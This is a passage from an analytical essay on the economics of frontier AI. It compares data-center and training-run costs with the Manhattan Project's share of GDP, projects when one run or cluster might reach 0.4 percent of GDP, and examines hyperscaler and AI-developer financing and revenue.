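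OpenAI's own descriptions of Stargate have moved in the same direction. It introduced Stargate as a company, called it an "overarching AI infrastructure platform" eight months later, and by April 2026 was calling it a "long-term effort." The sites are connected because OpenAI will use them. Stargate is best understood as one customer's purchasing plan, carried out by companies that each decide how much to risk on it.

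The comparison with the Manhattan Project is still useful for judging how much private capital will gather behind one AI developer, but it doesn't help much in judging whether any one company operates on the scale of a state. Oracle's forecast of $90–95 billion, which covers all of its customers, is a little under 0.3 percent of GDP.

### What the money buys

Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's money was spent on plant, most of it for making bomb fuel, for which the US government was the only customer. Most of an AI campus's cost is also capital expenditure, but about two-thirds of the total is for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a typical data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. That ratio implies that about $21 billion of the $31 billion for Abilene went on equipment.

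Investors worry that this equipment will lose its value within a few years, but Oracle's experience so far has been better than that. On the September call, its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said that Oracle had rented out every GPU whose contract expired that quarter at 20 percent above the old price, and that most of those GPUs were at least four years old. Oracle has an interest in saying so, and rents are high because computing is scarce. Chips of that age also date from before the boom, when companies bought far fewer. The harder test will come when the hundreds of thousands of chips at Abilene reach the same age, possibly during a glut of newer ones.

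Developers can find other tenants for AI data center sites. When OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion, Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. The Army could not have found another tenant for its uranium plant, K-25.

Both efforts spent extra money to save time. The Army built several fuel plants at once because it couldn't wait to learn which would work. OpenAI's partners chose to build their own gas plants because a grid connection could take years. Cleanview reports that an empty building ready for chips usually costs $9–11 billion a gigawatt, while Crusoe's chief executive put the company's own figure at $19.2 billion, including the gas plants. Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene in a year, faster than any others Cleanview had measured. But power and cooling faults took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter, and later buildings ran late. Amazon's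 campus in Indiana, which uses the grid, reached a gigawatt before Abilene did.

### How much could serve one training run

OpenAI uses its data centers both to train models and to answer customers' requests, and was doing both at Abilene by September 2025. The seven sites are spread from New Mexico to Michigan, and linking distant sites for one training run is harder than using a single campus. The cost of the largest working campus is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the cost of the equipment used for any one run so far.

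OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its newest model in April 2026, at Abilene. Only two buildings were operating by then, so the run used data centers worth at most $7.8 billion. That is 0.03 percent of GDP, about a sixteenth of the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. OpenAI also trained the later GPT-6 Astra there. Six buildings were ready by the time Magouyrk mentioned it in September, but two had only just opened, so the run probably used no more than four, worth $15.6 billion, or 0.05 percent of GDP.

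All of Abilene is 6 percent of the $500 billion pledge. Shackelford is close enough that OpenAI could plausibly join the two sites, but together they would still total only $84 billion, or 17 percent of the pledge. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have about five times Abilene's computing capacity by the end of 2028, though the projection predates Oracle's notice.

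At $41 billion a gigawatt, the 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI leased in August would cost $410 billion, or 1.3 percent of 2026 GDP. It would be the first single AI site to cost a larger share of national output than the entire Manhattan Project did. Only part of that cost would be attributable to any one model trained there.

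## The cost of training one frontier model and how fast it rises

The most expensive training run with a public cost estimate is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million, or 0.0016 percent of 2025 GDP. The Manhattan Project's share in its peak year was about 0.4 percent, roughly 260 times as large. If costs keep growing at their past rates, a single training run would reach that share in late 2032, and the hardware for a single cluster would reach it about three years earlier.

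### Four different costs

"The cost of a frontier model" can mean four different amounts. The amortized training cost is the share of a computing cluster's price attributed to the final run (the one that produces the released model), plus electricity and sometimes staff. The cluster's price is the full amount its owner pays to acquire it. A developer's yearly spending on research computing includes experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. The industry's total covers every company and every use, including answering customers' questions.

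| Cost | Example | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Grok 4, 2025 | $0.49 billion | 0.0016% |
| Hardware of the cluster | xAI's Colossus, March 2025 | $7 billion | 0.02% |
| A year's research computing | OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.02% |
| Industry total | Five hyperscalers worldwide, 2025 | over $400 billion | 1.3% |

The industry total of $400 billion is more than 800 times the $490 million cost of the run. As a share of GDP, frontier AI therefore appears either to cost the country almost nothing or to be affordable only to a superpower, depending on which figure is used.

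*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure for Colossus, which had 200,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, enough to use all of Colossus for 51 days. xAI still had the cluster afterwards, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent it and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year, according to clawdbytes (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI article.

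Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in spending on research computing went to the final runs of released models. Reporting on the same research, aigazine attributes $400 million to GPT-4.5 alone and puts OpenAI's total computing bill for the year at about $7 billion. The other $2 billion presumably went mostly to serving customers.

The cost of the cluster and research spending affect who can train a frontier model more than the cost of the training run does. A developer with $490 million could not have trained Grok 4 unless it also had access to a $7 billion cluster and already knew which methods would work.

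### The 2024 forecast of billion-dollar runs

The best-known estimate of how fast costs rise is in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Cottier and colleagues started with the price of the chips, servers and networking equipment used for each run. The equipment loses value as better chips appear, so they charged each run for the value lost while it lasted. Judging by how quickly chips improve for the money, they assumed that $100 of equipment would be worth $72 a year later. Their approximation is:

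cost of run = value of one chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

The hardware cost of a training run can be estimated from the value the equipment loses during the run. New equipment initially loses value at a rate of 32 percent a year, so three months on a new cluster cost 8 percent of the cluster's price, including chips, servers and network. Electricity is extra. By this method, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, on hardware that had cost $800 million to buy.

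The analysis covers 41 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. It found that training costs have grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead gives nearly the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, but costs about twice as high. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost outsiders can only estimate, raises the growth rate to about 3-fold a year.

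On average, AI chips made up 44 percent of the cost of a training run, other server components 29 percent, networking 17 percent and electricity about a tenth. For four models, Cottier and colleagues also counted experiments and research staff. Staff, including their shares in the company, then accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost, and energy for 2 to 6 percent. Despite its small share of the cost, electricity supply often determines when a data center can open.

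The forecast that a training run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027 comes from multiplying GPT-4's $40 million cost by 2.4 each year, which gives about $1.1 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run as early as 2024.

The forecast period ends in a few weeks, and no public estimate has reached a billion dollars. The trend implied a cost of about $310 million by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million for 246 million chip-hours works out to $1.99 per chip-hour, which looks like a rental price. If rental prices still give costs about twice as high as amortization does, Grok 4's amortized cost was nearer $250 million, a little below the trend.

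The highest known training cost has hardly changed since. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, while the 2024 trend implied an eighteenfold rise. The actual rise works out to about 2.0-fold a year, at the bottom of that trend's confidence interval.

The public record may be missing the largest runs, because developers now keep their training computation secret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably used no more than four buildings at Abilene, which hold about $10.6 billion of equipment. Three months there would cost about $850 million by the 2024 formula, plus electricity. A longer run could have cost more than a billion dollars. The forecast was therefore roughly right about what a leading developer could spend on one run, but there is no good evidence that any developer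 has spent that much.

Epoch AI (2026) now estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold estimate. Differences in starting year and in the models included probably explain much of the gap. Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If the 3.5-fold and 5-fold rates cover the same models, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation as it did the year before.

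### Why clusters have grown more slowly than runs

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers, which they define as clusters on a single campus, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. Between 2019 and early 2025, the hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year. Their computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the power of each chip both grew 1.6-fold.

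A run's cost depends on the cluster's price and how long the run lasts. Run length grew about 1.2-fold a year. Dividing the 2.4-fold annual growth in run cost by 1.2 gives 2.0-fold growth in cluster price, close to the 1.9-fold that Pilz and colleagues found by a different method. But when Cottier and colleagues directly estimated the purchase price of the hardware behind 40 models, they got growth of 2.5-fold a year. They attribute the difference to the two calculations using different models. Pilz and colleagues think their cluster data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the data include about half the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

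If the trends continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. If GDP grows 4.5 percent a year in current dollars, that cost would be about 0.5 percent of GDP. Pilz and colleagues think developers could get the chips and the money but doubt they could get the power, since no existing industrial site uses nearly as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Developers might avoid this problem by spreading one training run over several sites.

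The trend has held up well so far. It implies a leading cluster with about $20 billion of hardware in November 2026, and the nearly finished campus at Abilene has about $21 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is larger. The 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026 would match the 2030 projection if its owner builds all of it on time.

### When one run or one cluster would cost 0.4 percent of GDP

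Both the cost and the economy grow, so the time to reach a given share depends on the ratio of their growth rates:

years = ln(target ÷ starting cost) ÷ ln(yearly cost growth ÷ yearly GDP growth)

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm, and the target is 0.4 percent of GDP on the starting date. For a single run, suppose the cost is $1 billion at the start of 2027, when GDP will be about $33 trillion a year. The calculation goes as follows:

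1. The target is 0.4 percent of $33 trillion, or $132 billion, which is 132 times the starting cost.
2. A cost that grows 2.4-fold, in an economy that grows 1.045-fold, gains on GDP by a factor of 2.30 a year.
3. ln(132) is 4.88 and ln(2.30) is 0.83, so the run needs 5.9 years.

That gives late 2032. The cluster's cost starts at $7 billion in March 2025 and, growing 1.9-fold a year, reaches the $120 billion target in 4.8 years, at the end of 2029. The table also includes the total computing bill of one developer, Anthropic. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

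| Cost | Starting point | Growth per year | Reaches 0.4% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final run | $1 billion, start of 2027 | 3.5-fold | Early 2031 |
| One final run | same | 2.4-fold | Late 2032 |
| One final run | same | 2.0-fold | Mid-2034 |
| One final run | same | 1.5-fold | Mid-2040 |
| Hardware of one cluster | $7 billion, March 2025 | 2.5-fold | Mid-2028 |
| Hardware of one cluster | same | 1.9-fold | End of 2029 |
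| Hardware of one cluster | same | 1.5-fold | Early 2033 |
| One developer's computing | $40 billion a year, third quarter of 2026 | 4-fold | Mid-2027 |
| One developer's computing | same | 2-fold | Mid-2028 |
| One developer's computing | same | 1.5-fold | Late 2029 |

The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting cost. Halving the cost of the first run to $500 million delays the date by only ten months, but slowing growth from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year delays it by more than seven years.

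The date for a single run is the least plausible in the table. Cost growth of 2.4-fold a year depends partly on runs getting longer, and a three-month run that lengthened 1.2-fold a year would last nearly nine months by late 2032. Developers have good reason to avoid runs that long, since better chips and methods would arrive before the run ended. If runs stop getting longer, their cost can grow only about as fast as the cost of the cluster. At that rate, 1.9-fold a year, the date moves to early 2035.

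Such a run would also need a cluster that costs far more than the run itself, so financing the cluster would become a problem years before financing the run did. By the 2024 formula, nine months of training use up about 24 percent of the hardware's value. A run costing 0.4 percent of GDP would therefore need hardware worth about 1.7 percent of GDP, roughly four times the Manhattan Project's peak-year share, on one site or a few linked ones. A three-month run would need hardware worth 5 percent of GDP, well above the 3.6 percent a year in Van Nieuwerburgh's central projection for all American AI data centers.

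Two adjustments change the estimated date when a cluster would take 0.4 percent of GDP in one year. The $7 billion leaves out buildings and power equipment, which add about half as much again, and including them brings the date forward by about eight months. But an owner who spreads the purchase over two years spends only half as much in each, so the cluster's price would have to be twice as high to reach 0.4 percent, which delays the date by a little over a year. If the trend holds, around 2030 is a reasonable estimate.

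A single developer's annual computing bill reaches 0.4 percent of GDP long before the cost of training one model does. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its bill has been growing about 3-fold a year. The bill covers serving customers as well as research, so it is the cost of a whole business rather than one project. Still, a company that spends 0.4 percent of GDP a year on computing can put much of that computing into one model for a few months.

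None of these growth rates can last. Most AI computing still goes to other uses, as Epoch AI points out, so frontier developers have been able to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the supply. To keep up 4-fold growth in computing, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year from about $1 trillion in 2027, according to a calculation that clawdbytes summarizes.

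### Why a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper

The latest evidence from Anthropic suggests that leading models may already need smaller training runs than the trend implies. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations) to train. Some of the models below that threshold set new records. Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms, the methods used to design and train models.

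Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. At that model's cost per operation, 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $100 million. Most of the 2026 Claude models would have cost less than that to train, even before allowing for newer chips. The 2024 trend implied that the most expensive run would cost about $740 million by July 2026, and Anthropic now spends more than $100 million a day on computing.

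The largest frontier models may have cost more than $100 million to train, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the count includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models took more than 10^26 FLOPs and that the one it plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, that run would cost about $1.5 billion. This is one outsider's guess, but Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out a billion-dollar run soon. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, credits better algorithms with much of the recent gain in capability but still calls computing an important foundation of AI research. McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently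 than its rivals, so its rivals' runs may be larger.

Part of the recent gain in capability comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage. Their scores on the company's capability index still rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the model with the $400 million final run, scored 137 on the same index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149, although it was worse at predicting text.

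OpenAI made a similar change. It used to increase training computation about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but it used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI treats this as an exception and argues that larger runs could return, because the supply of computing has grown so much relative to the size of a run.

The price of using AI has fallen even more clearly than the cost of training it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

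The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins. A reader of their article points out that developers also sell some services at a loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the yearly decline, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

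These are prices for running a model, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of training one. But the two are linked, because a smaller model that performs as well is usually cheaper both to run and to train.

### Why staying first gets more expensive anyway

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance can fall while the cost of training the best model rises, because the best model keeps improving. Suppose that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of training a model of given ability to a third each year, and that the leading developer spends 2.4 times as much each year. The threefold saving is assumed for easy arithmetic, though Nesov guesses that the training improvements available in 2026 were worth about that much.

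| Year | The leader's newest model | Matching the leader's year-0 model | Matching the leader's model of a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.14 billion |
| 1 | $2.4 billion | $0.33 billion | $0.33 billion |
| 2 | $5.8 billion | $0.11 billion | $0.80 billion |
| 3 | $13.8 billion | $0.04 billion | $1.9 billion |

By year 3, efficiency gains have cut the cost of training the original model to 4 percent of its initial level, while the newest model costs fourteen times that initial level. The last column matters most for the argument about states. A developer that stays exactly one year behind pays about a seventh of what the leader pays, but its bill also grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, its runs would reach 0.4 percent of GDP in early 2035, a little over two years after the leader's.

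A leading developer won't use the savings from better algorithms to cut its spending as long as a better model brings in more than the extra training costs, or as long as it fears that a rival will spend the money instead. Many algorithmic improvements also work better at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that saves about 10 percent in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Developers with the biggest clusters gain the most from such techniques, even if small developers can read about them.

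### The cost of coming second

Companies that follow the leader save money on research as well as on training. If only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs, most of the rest went to finding out what works. Epoch AI concludes that a competitor who learns what works from the leader could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. The saving could well be larger than what espionage saved the Soviet bomb program.

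The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, whose December 2024 technical report on its V3 model put the cost of training at $5.6 million, about a seventh of the amortized cost of GPT-4. DeepSeek calculated this by pricing 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, and expressly left out its earlier research and experiments. Many readers nevertheless took the figure as the cost of developing the model and compared it with American companies' spending on entire data centers, even though these are the two furthest apart of the four costs.

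Distillation makes it even cheaper to follow the leading developers. A developer has a strong model write answers to many questions, then trains a smaller model on those answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model. One of the resulting small models outperformed a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning instead. In its report, DeepSeek cautioned that going beyond AI's current limits might still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning. Because distillation needs a strong model to copy, its cost is a poor guide to what the first such model has to cost.

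DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the best open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A government or company that wants the abilities of last year's frontier models can therefore often get them without paying for training.

Developers that stay close behind the leaders by imitating them still need a lot of computing to run experiments. Awesome Capital (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's research, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai put 58 percent of its spending in the first half of 2025 into computing for research and training. Computing made up 57 to 70 percent of spending at Z.ai, its Chinese rival MiniMax and Anthropic, though Anthropic spent far more in total, $9.7 billion in 2025.

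Chinese developers have much less computing power. Pilz and colleagues found 75 percent of the computing power in their data in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. The computing power of leading clusters grows 2.5-fold a year, so a site that size is about three years behind the trend. Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than that, which suggests that a follower can save a lot through efficiency and imitation, although some Chinese developers also rent computing abroad.

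Followers that train models cheaply also face a commercial problem, because the leaders' prices for older abilities fall too. OpenAI itself released GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that cut the price of answering a science question so much. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives this as one reason why open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A follower may need only a seventh of the leader's training budget, but it must fund that from a much smaller income, and the amount more than doubles every year.

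## Whether private companies can keep paying

The argument that rising costs will leave frontier training to states has four premises:

1. The cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the economy.
2. Beyond some level, private investors will not or cannot pay.
3. States can pay, and will.
4. No cheaper route keeps anyone else at the frontier.

The conclusion depends on all four assumptions. Past growth rates support the first, and the low cost of imitation is the main reason to doubt the fourth. The second seemed safe in 2020, when spending $80 billion a year looked beyond any company's means. It now depends on whether lenders, shareholders and customers will keep paying for data centers that the hyperscalers can no longer fund from their own income.

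### Spending overtakes cash flow

A company's operating cash flow is the money its business brings in before it invests any of it. The five largest hyperscalers used to pay for their data centers with this money. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that their capital expenditure in 2026 will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Epoch AI found in the companies' filings that capital expenditure was growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. At those rates, capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

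The results for that quarter were close to the forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than their operating cash flow. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies together had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year before. Oracle, the fifth company, was already spending more than its operating cash flow. The five companies' total capital expenditure for 2026 could therefore end up above or below their combined operating cash flow. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an estimate just below it.

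The companies can spend more than their cash flow without being in trouble, since businesses routinely borrow to build things that last for years. Meta alone has over $82 billion in cash and securities. The difficulty is that spending is growing faster than cash flow. If both started at $800 billion in 2026 and kept growing at the rates Epoch AI found, the companies would need $376 billion of outside money in 2027 and $1.1 trillion in 2028. The 2028 sum is about 3 percent of GDP and nearly a tenth of all the investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) in the two American markets that The Information sizes at $8 trillion and $3.5 trillion.

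FactSet (2026) gives analysts' estimates of more than $900 billion in capital expenditure by the 2028 fiscal year, well below the $2.3 trillion that 70 percent growth would produce. Fitzgerald expects faster growth than these analysts do and thinks four of the companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

Some shareholders have already objected to the spending. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after it raised the low end of its spending forecast, even though its third-quarter profits beat expectations (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan."

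### Hyperion and the money from outside

Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outsiders will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion the hyperscalers need from 2025 to 2028. About $800 billion of it would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market. The companies also have about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion doesn't appear on their balance sheets.

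Much of the borrowing goes through special-purpose vehicles. These companies are each created for a single project, and they own the asset and owe the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh gives the example of Hyperion, a 2-gigawatt campus that Meta is building in Louisiana for about $30 billion.

Meta first owned all of Hyperion, then sold 80 percent to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion at 6.58 percent interest. Fortune (2025) reports that the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds. Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029 under five successive four-year leases, the last ending in 2049, when the bonds fall due. Meta can leave at any renewal, but the venture would then sell the property, and Meta would have to pay the difference if the price were below a guaranteed minimum. This guarantee set off a bidding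 war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

Meta will have to either renew the leases or honor the guarantee, but accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet for now. In return, it pays at least one percentage point more in interest than it would on its own bonds, or over $5 billion across the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the deal is still worth it for Meta because investors value the company like a software business, and a lot of debt and buildings on its balance sheet could lower that valuation.

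The deal brings in less outside money than it seems to. At $15 billion a gigawatt, Hyperion costs close to what Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for buildings and power alone. Computing equipment for 2 gigawatts would cost another $56 billion at his prices, and hyperscalers mostly buy equipment with their own money. On those figures, the joint venture is paying for about a third of the finished site. The lenders are also relying on Meta's promise, so the deal reduces how much more Meta can borrow, even though its accounts don't show the debt.

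AI developers have also raised large sums, despite having weaker credit than Meta. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized sales were below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which a special-purpose vehicle will own and lease to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers.

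Two suppliers made this debt easier to sell. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google gave similar support for the data center rents. Most of the debt backed by Broadcom pays 5.75 percent interest. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without that backing, at 8.5 percent, and agreed to be repaid last.

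Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. That seems right for the next year or two, but the financing method depends on guarantors, whose credit is also limited. Broadcom and its lenders describe the chip deal as the first in a program of more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. If Broadcom guaranteed debt at the same rate throughout the program, its guarantees would total around $600 billion.

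The Information described capital, not computing, as the main bottleneck in the buildout when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out AI chips and are much smaller than the hyperscalers. Both views can be correct, because lenders treat a borrower backed by Google or Broadcom very differently from one that has to borrow on its own credit.

### What the customers pay

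The bomb had no private buyers, so the Manhattan Project isn't evidence that only a government can fund a project of that size. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the bomb with energy technology, which succeeds only if private customers want to buy it. AI also depends on private customers, and investors will keep funding it only as long as they believe that those customers will eventually repay them.

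Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). More than 1,900 customers had each paid the company over $1 million in the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them had paid over $10 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports these counts from the company's stock market filing.

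OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The company expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). It also expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, about 80 percent above its earlier forecast.

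| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | About $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Spending on computing | About $50 billion committed for 2026 | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |
| Long-term commitments, mostly for computing | $665 billion (end of 2025) | $895 billion (autumn 2026) |
| Latest share sale | $20 billion, still open in December | Over $100 billion, in November |

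At the third-quarter rate, the two companies together take in $108 billion a year, or 0.34 percent of GDP. Their customers are already paying them nearly as large a share of output as the government spent on the bomb in 1944.

The figure for OpenAI's commitments comes from *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), an account of a report in The Information. The commitments run to 2030, so they average about $133 billion a year, or roughly 0.4 percent of GDP. If OpenAI meets them, one unprofitable company will be spending on close to the scale of a state, although the computing will serve customers as well as train models. OpenAI has since raised its plans, giving investors a computing target of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The July presentation also forecast that OpenAI would burn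 $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, which investors would have to supply.

Investors now treat Anthropic and OpenAI differently. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic completed a record stock market listing, while OpenAI struggled to close a much smaller funding round. Anthropic lost about 3 cents for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and OpenAI lost $1.35. This weakens the second premise, that private investors would all stop at the same level. If investors refuse to fund one developer, another company will probably take the lead.

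### How much revenue would be enough

Current revenue is still far too small to repay the whole buildout. To see how much would be enough, suppose that companies spend the same amount on AI data centers every year and that everything they buy lasts six years, the life Alphabet assigns to its servers. Suppose also that investors want a return of 10 percent a year. That is more than lenders charged on Anthropic's chips, but shareholders expect more than lenders do. The yearly payment needed to recover one dollar is:

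payment = 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^−6) = $0.23

In the first year the companies pay for one batch of equipment. By the sixth year they are paying for six, so their payments reach 6 × 0.23, or 1.38, times their yearly spending. These payments exclude electricity, staff and other costs. The table is based on the assumptions that GDP stays at $32 trillion and that 60 percent of revenue is available to pay for data centers, since computing makes up 57 to 70 percent of spending at the developers with published figures.

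| Yearly spending | In dollars | Payments to investors from the sixth year | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of GDP | $320 billion | $441 billion | $735 billion, or 2.3 percent of GDP |
| 3 percent of GDP | $960 billion | $1,323 billion | $2,204 billion, or 6.9 percent of GDP |

Sustaining spending of 1 percent of GDP, near the low end of the estimates for American AI data centers in 2026, would require almost seven times the current revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. To reach that level in six years, their combined sales would have to grow 38 percent a year, well below their current growth rate. Spending of 3 percent, somewhat above the hyperscalers' projected worldwide total for 2026, would require about twenty times their current revenue, or growth of 65 percent a year over the same period. These multiples somewhat overstate the growth needed, because Google, Microsoft and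 others also sell AI to final customers. OpenAI's payments to its cloud providers don't count as extra revenue, since the money comes from OpenAI's own customers and investors.

The revenue needed isn't very sensitive to the return investors want. If they want 15 percent, it rises from $735 billion to about $850 billion for the smaller program. If the equipment lasted only four years, the revenue needed would fall to about $670 billion, because the companies would be paying for four batches at a time instead of six. But they would have a third less equipment to earn it with, so each batch would have to bring in 37 percent more a year. Buildings last longer than chips, which lowers the payments in the early years.

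Private companies can therefore probably keep spending 1 percent of GDP on AI if it keeps selling well. To sustain 3 percent, AI would have to become one of the country's largest industries, though its customers could be anywhere. Jassy told investors that Amazon's cloud division alone could reach a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years. That is an executive's hope, but a trillion dollars would be nearly half the revenue needed to sustain 3 percent.

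### Chips, tenants and a market fall

Lenders to AI data centers face the risk that chips will lose value faster than borrowers repay their loans. Alphabet depreciates servers by equal amounts over six years, so $100 of servers would be on its books at $50 after three years. At the rate of decline that Cottier and colleagues assumed in their study of training costs, the same servers would be worth $37. A lender who financed the full $100 over five years at 5.75 percent, with equal yearly payments, would still be owed $43 after three years. One weakness of data center finance, according to the real estate investment journal PREA Quarterly (2026), is that chips can lose their value before their leases end.

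Evidence on the chips' actual value is mixed. In September, Oracle was renting out four-year-old chips at higher prices than before. By early December, a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates was appearing beside The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

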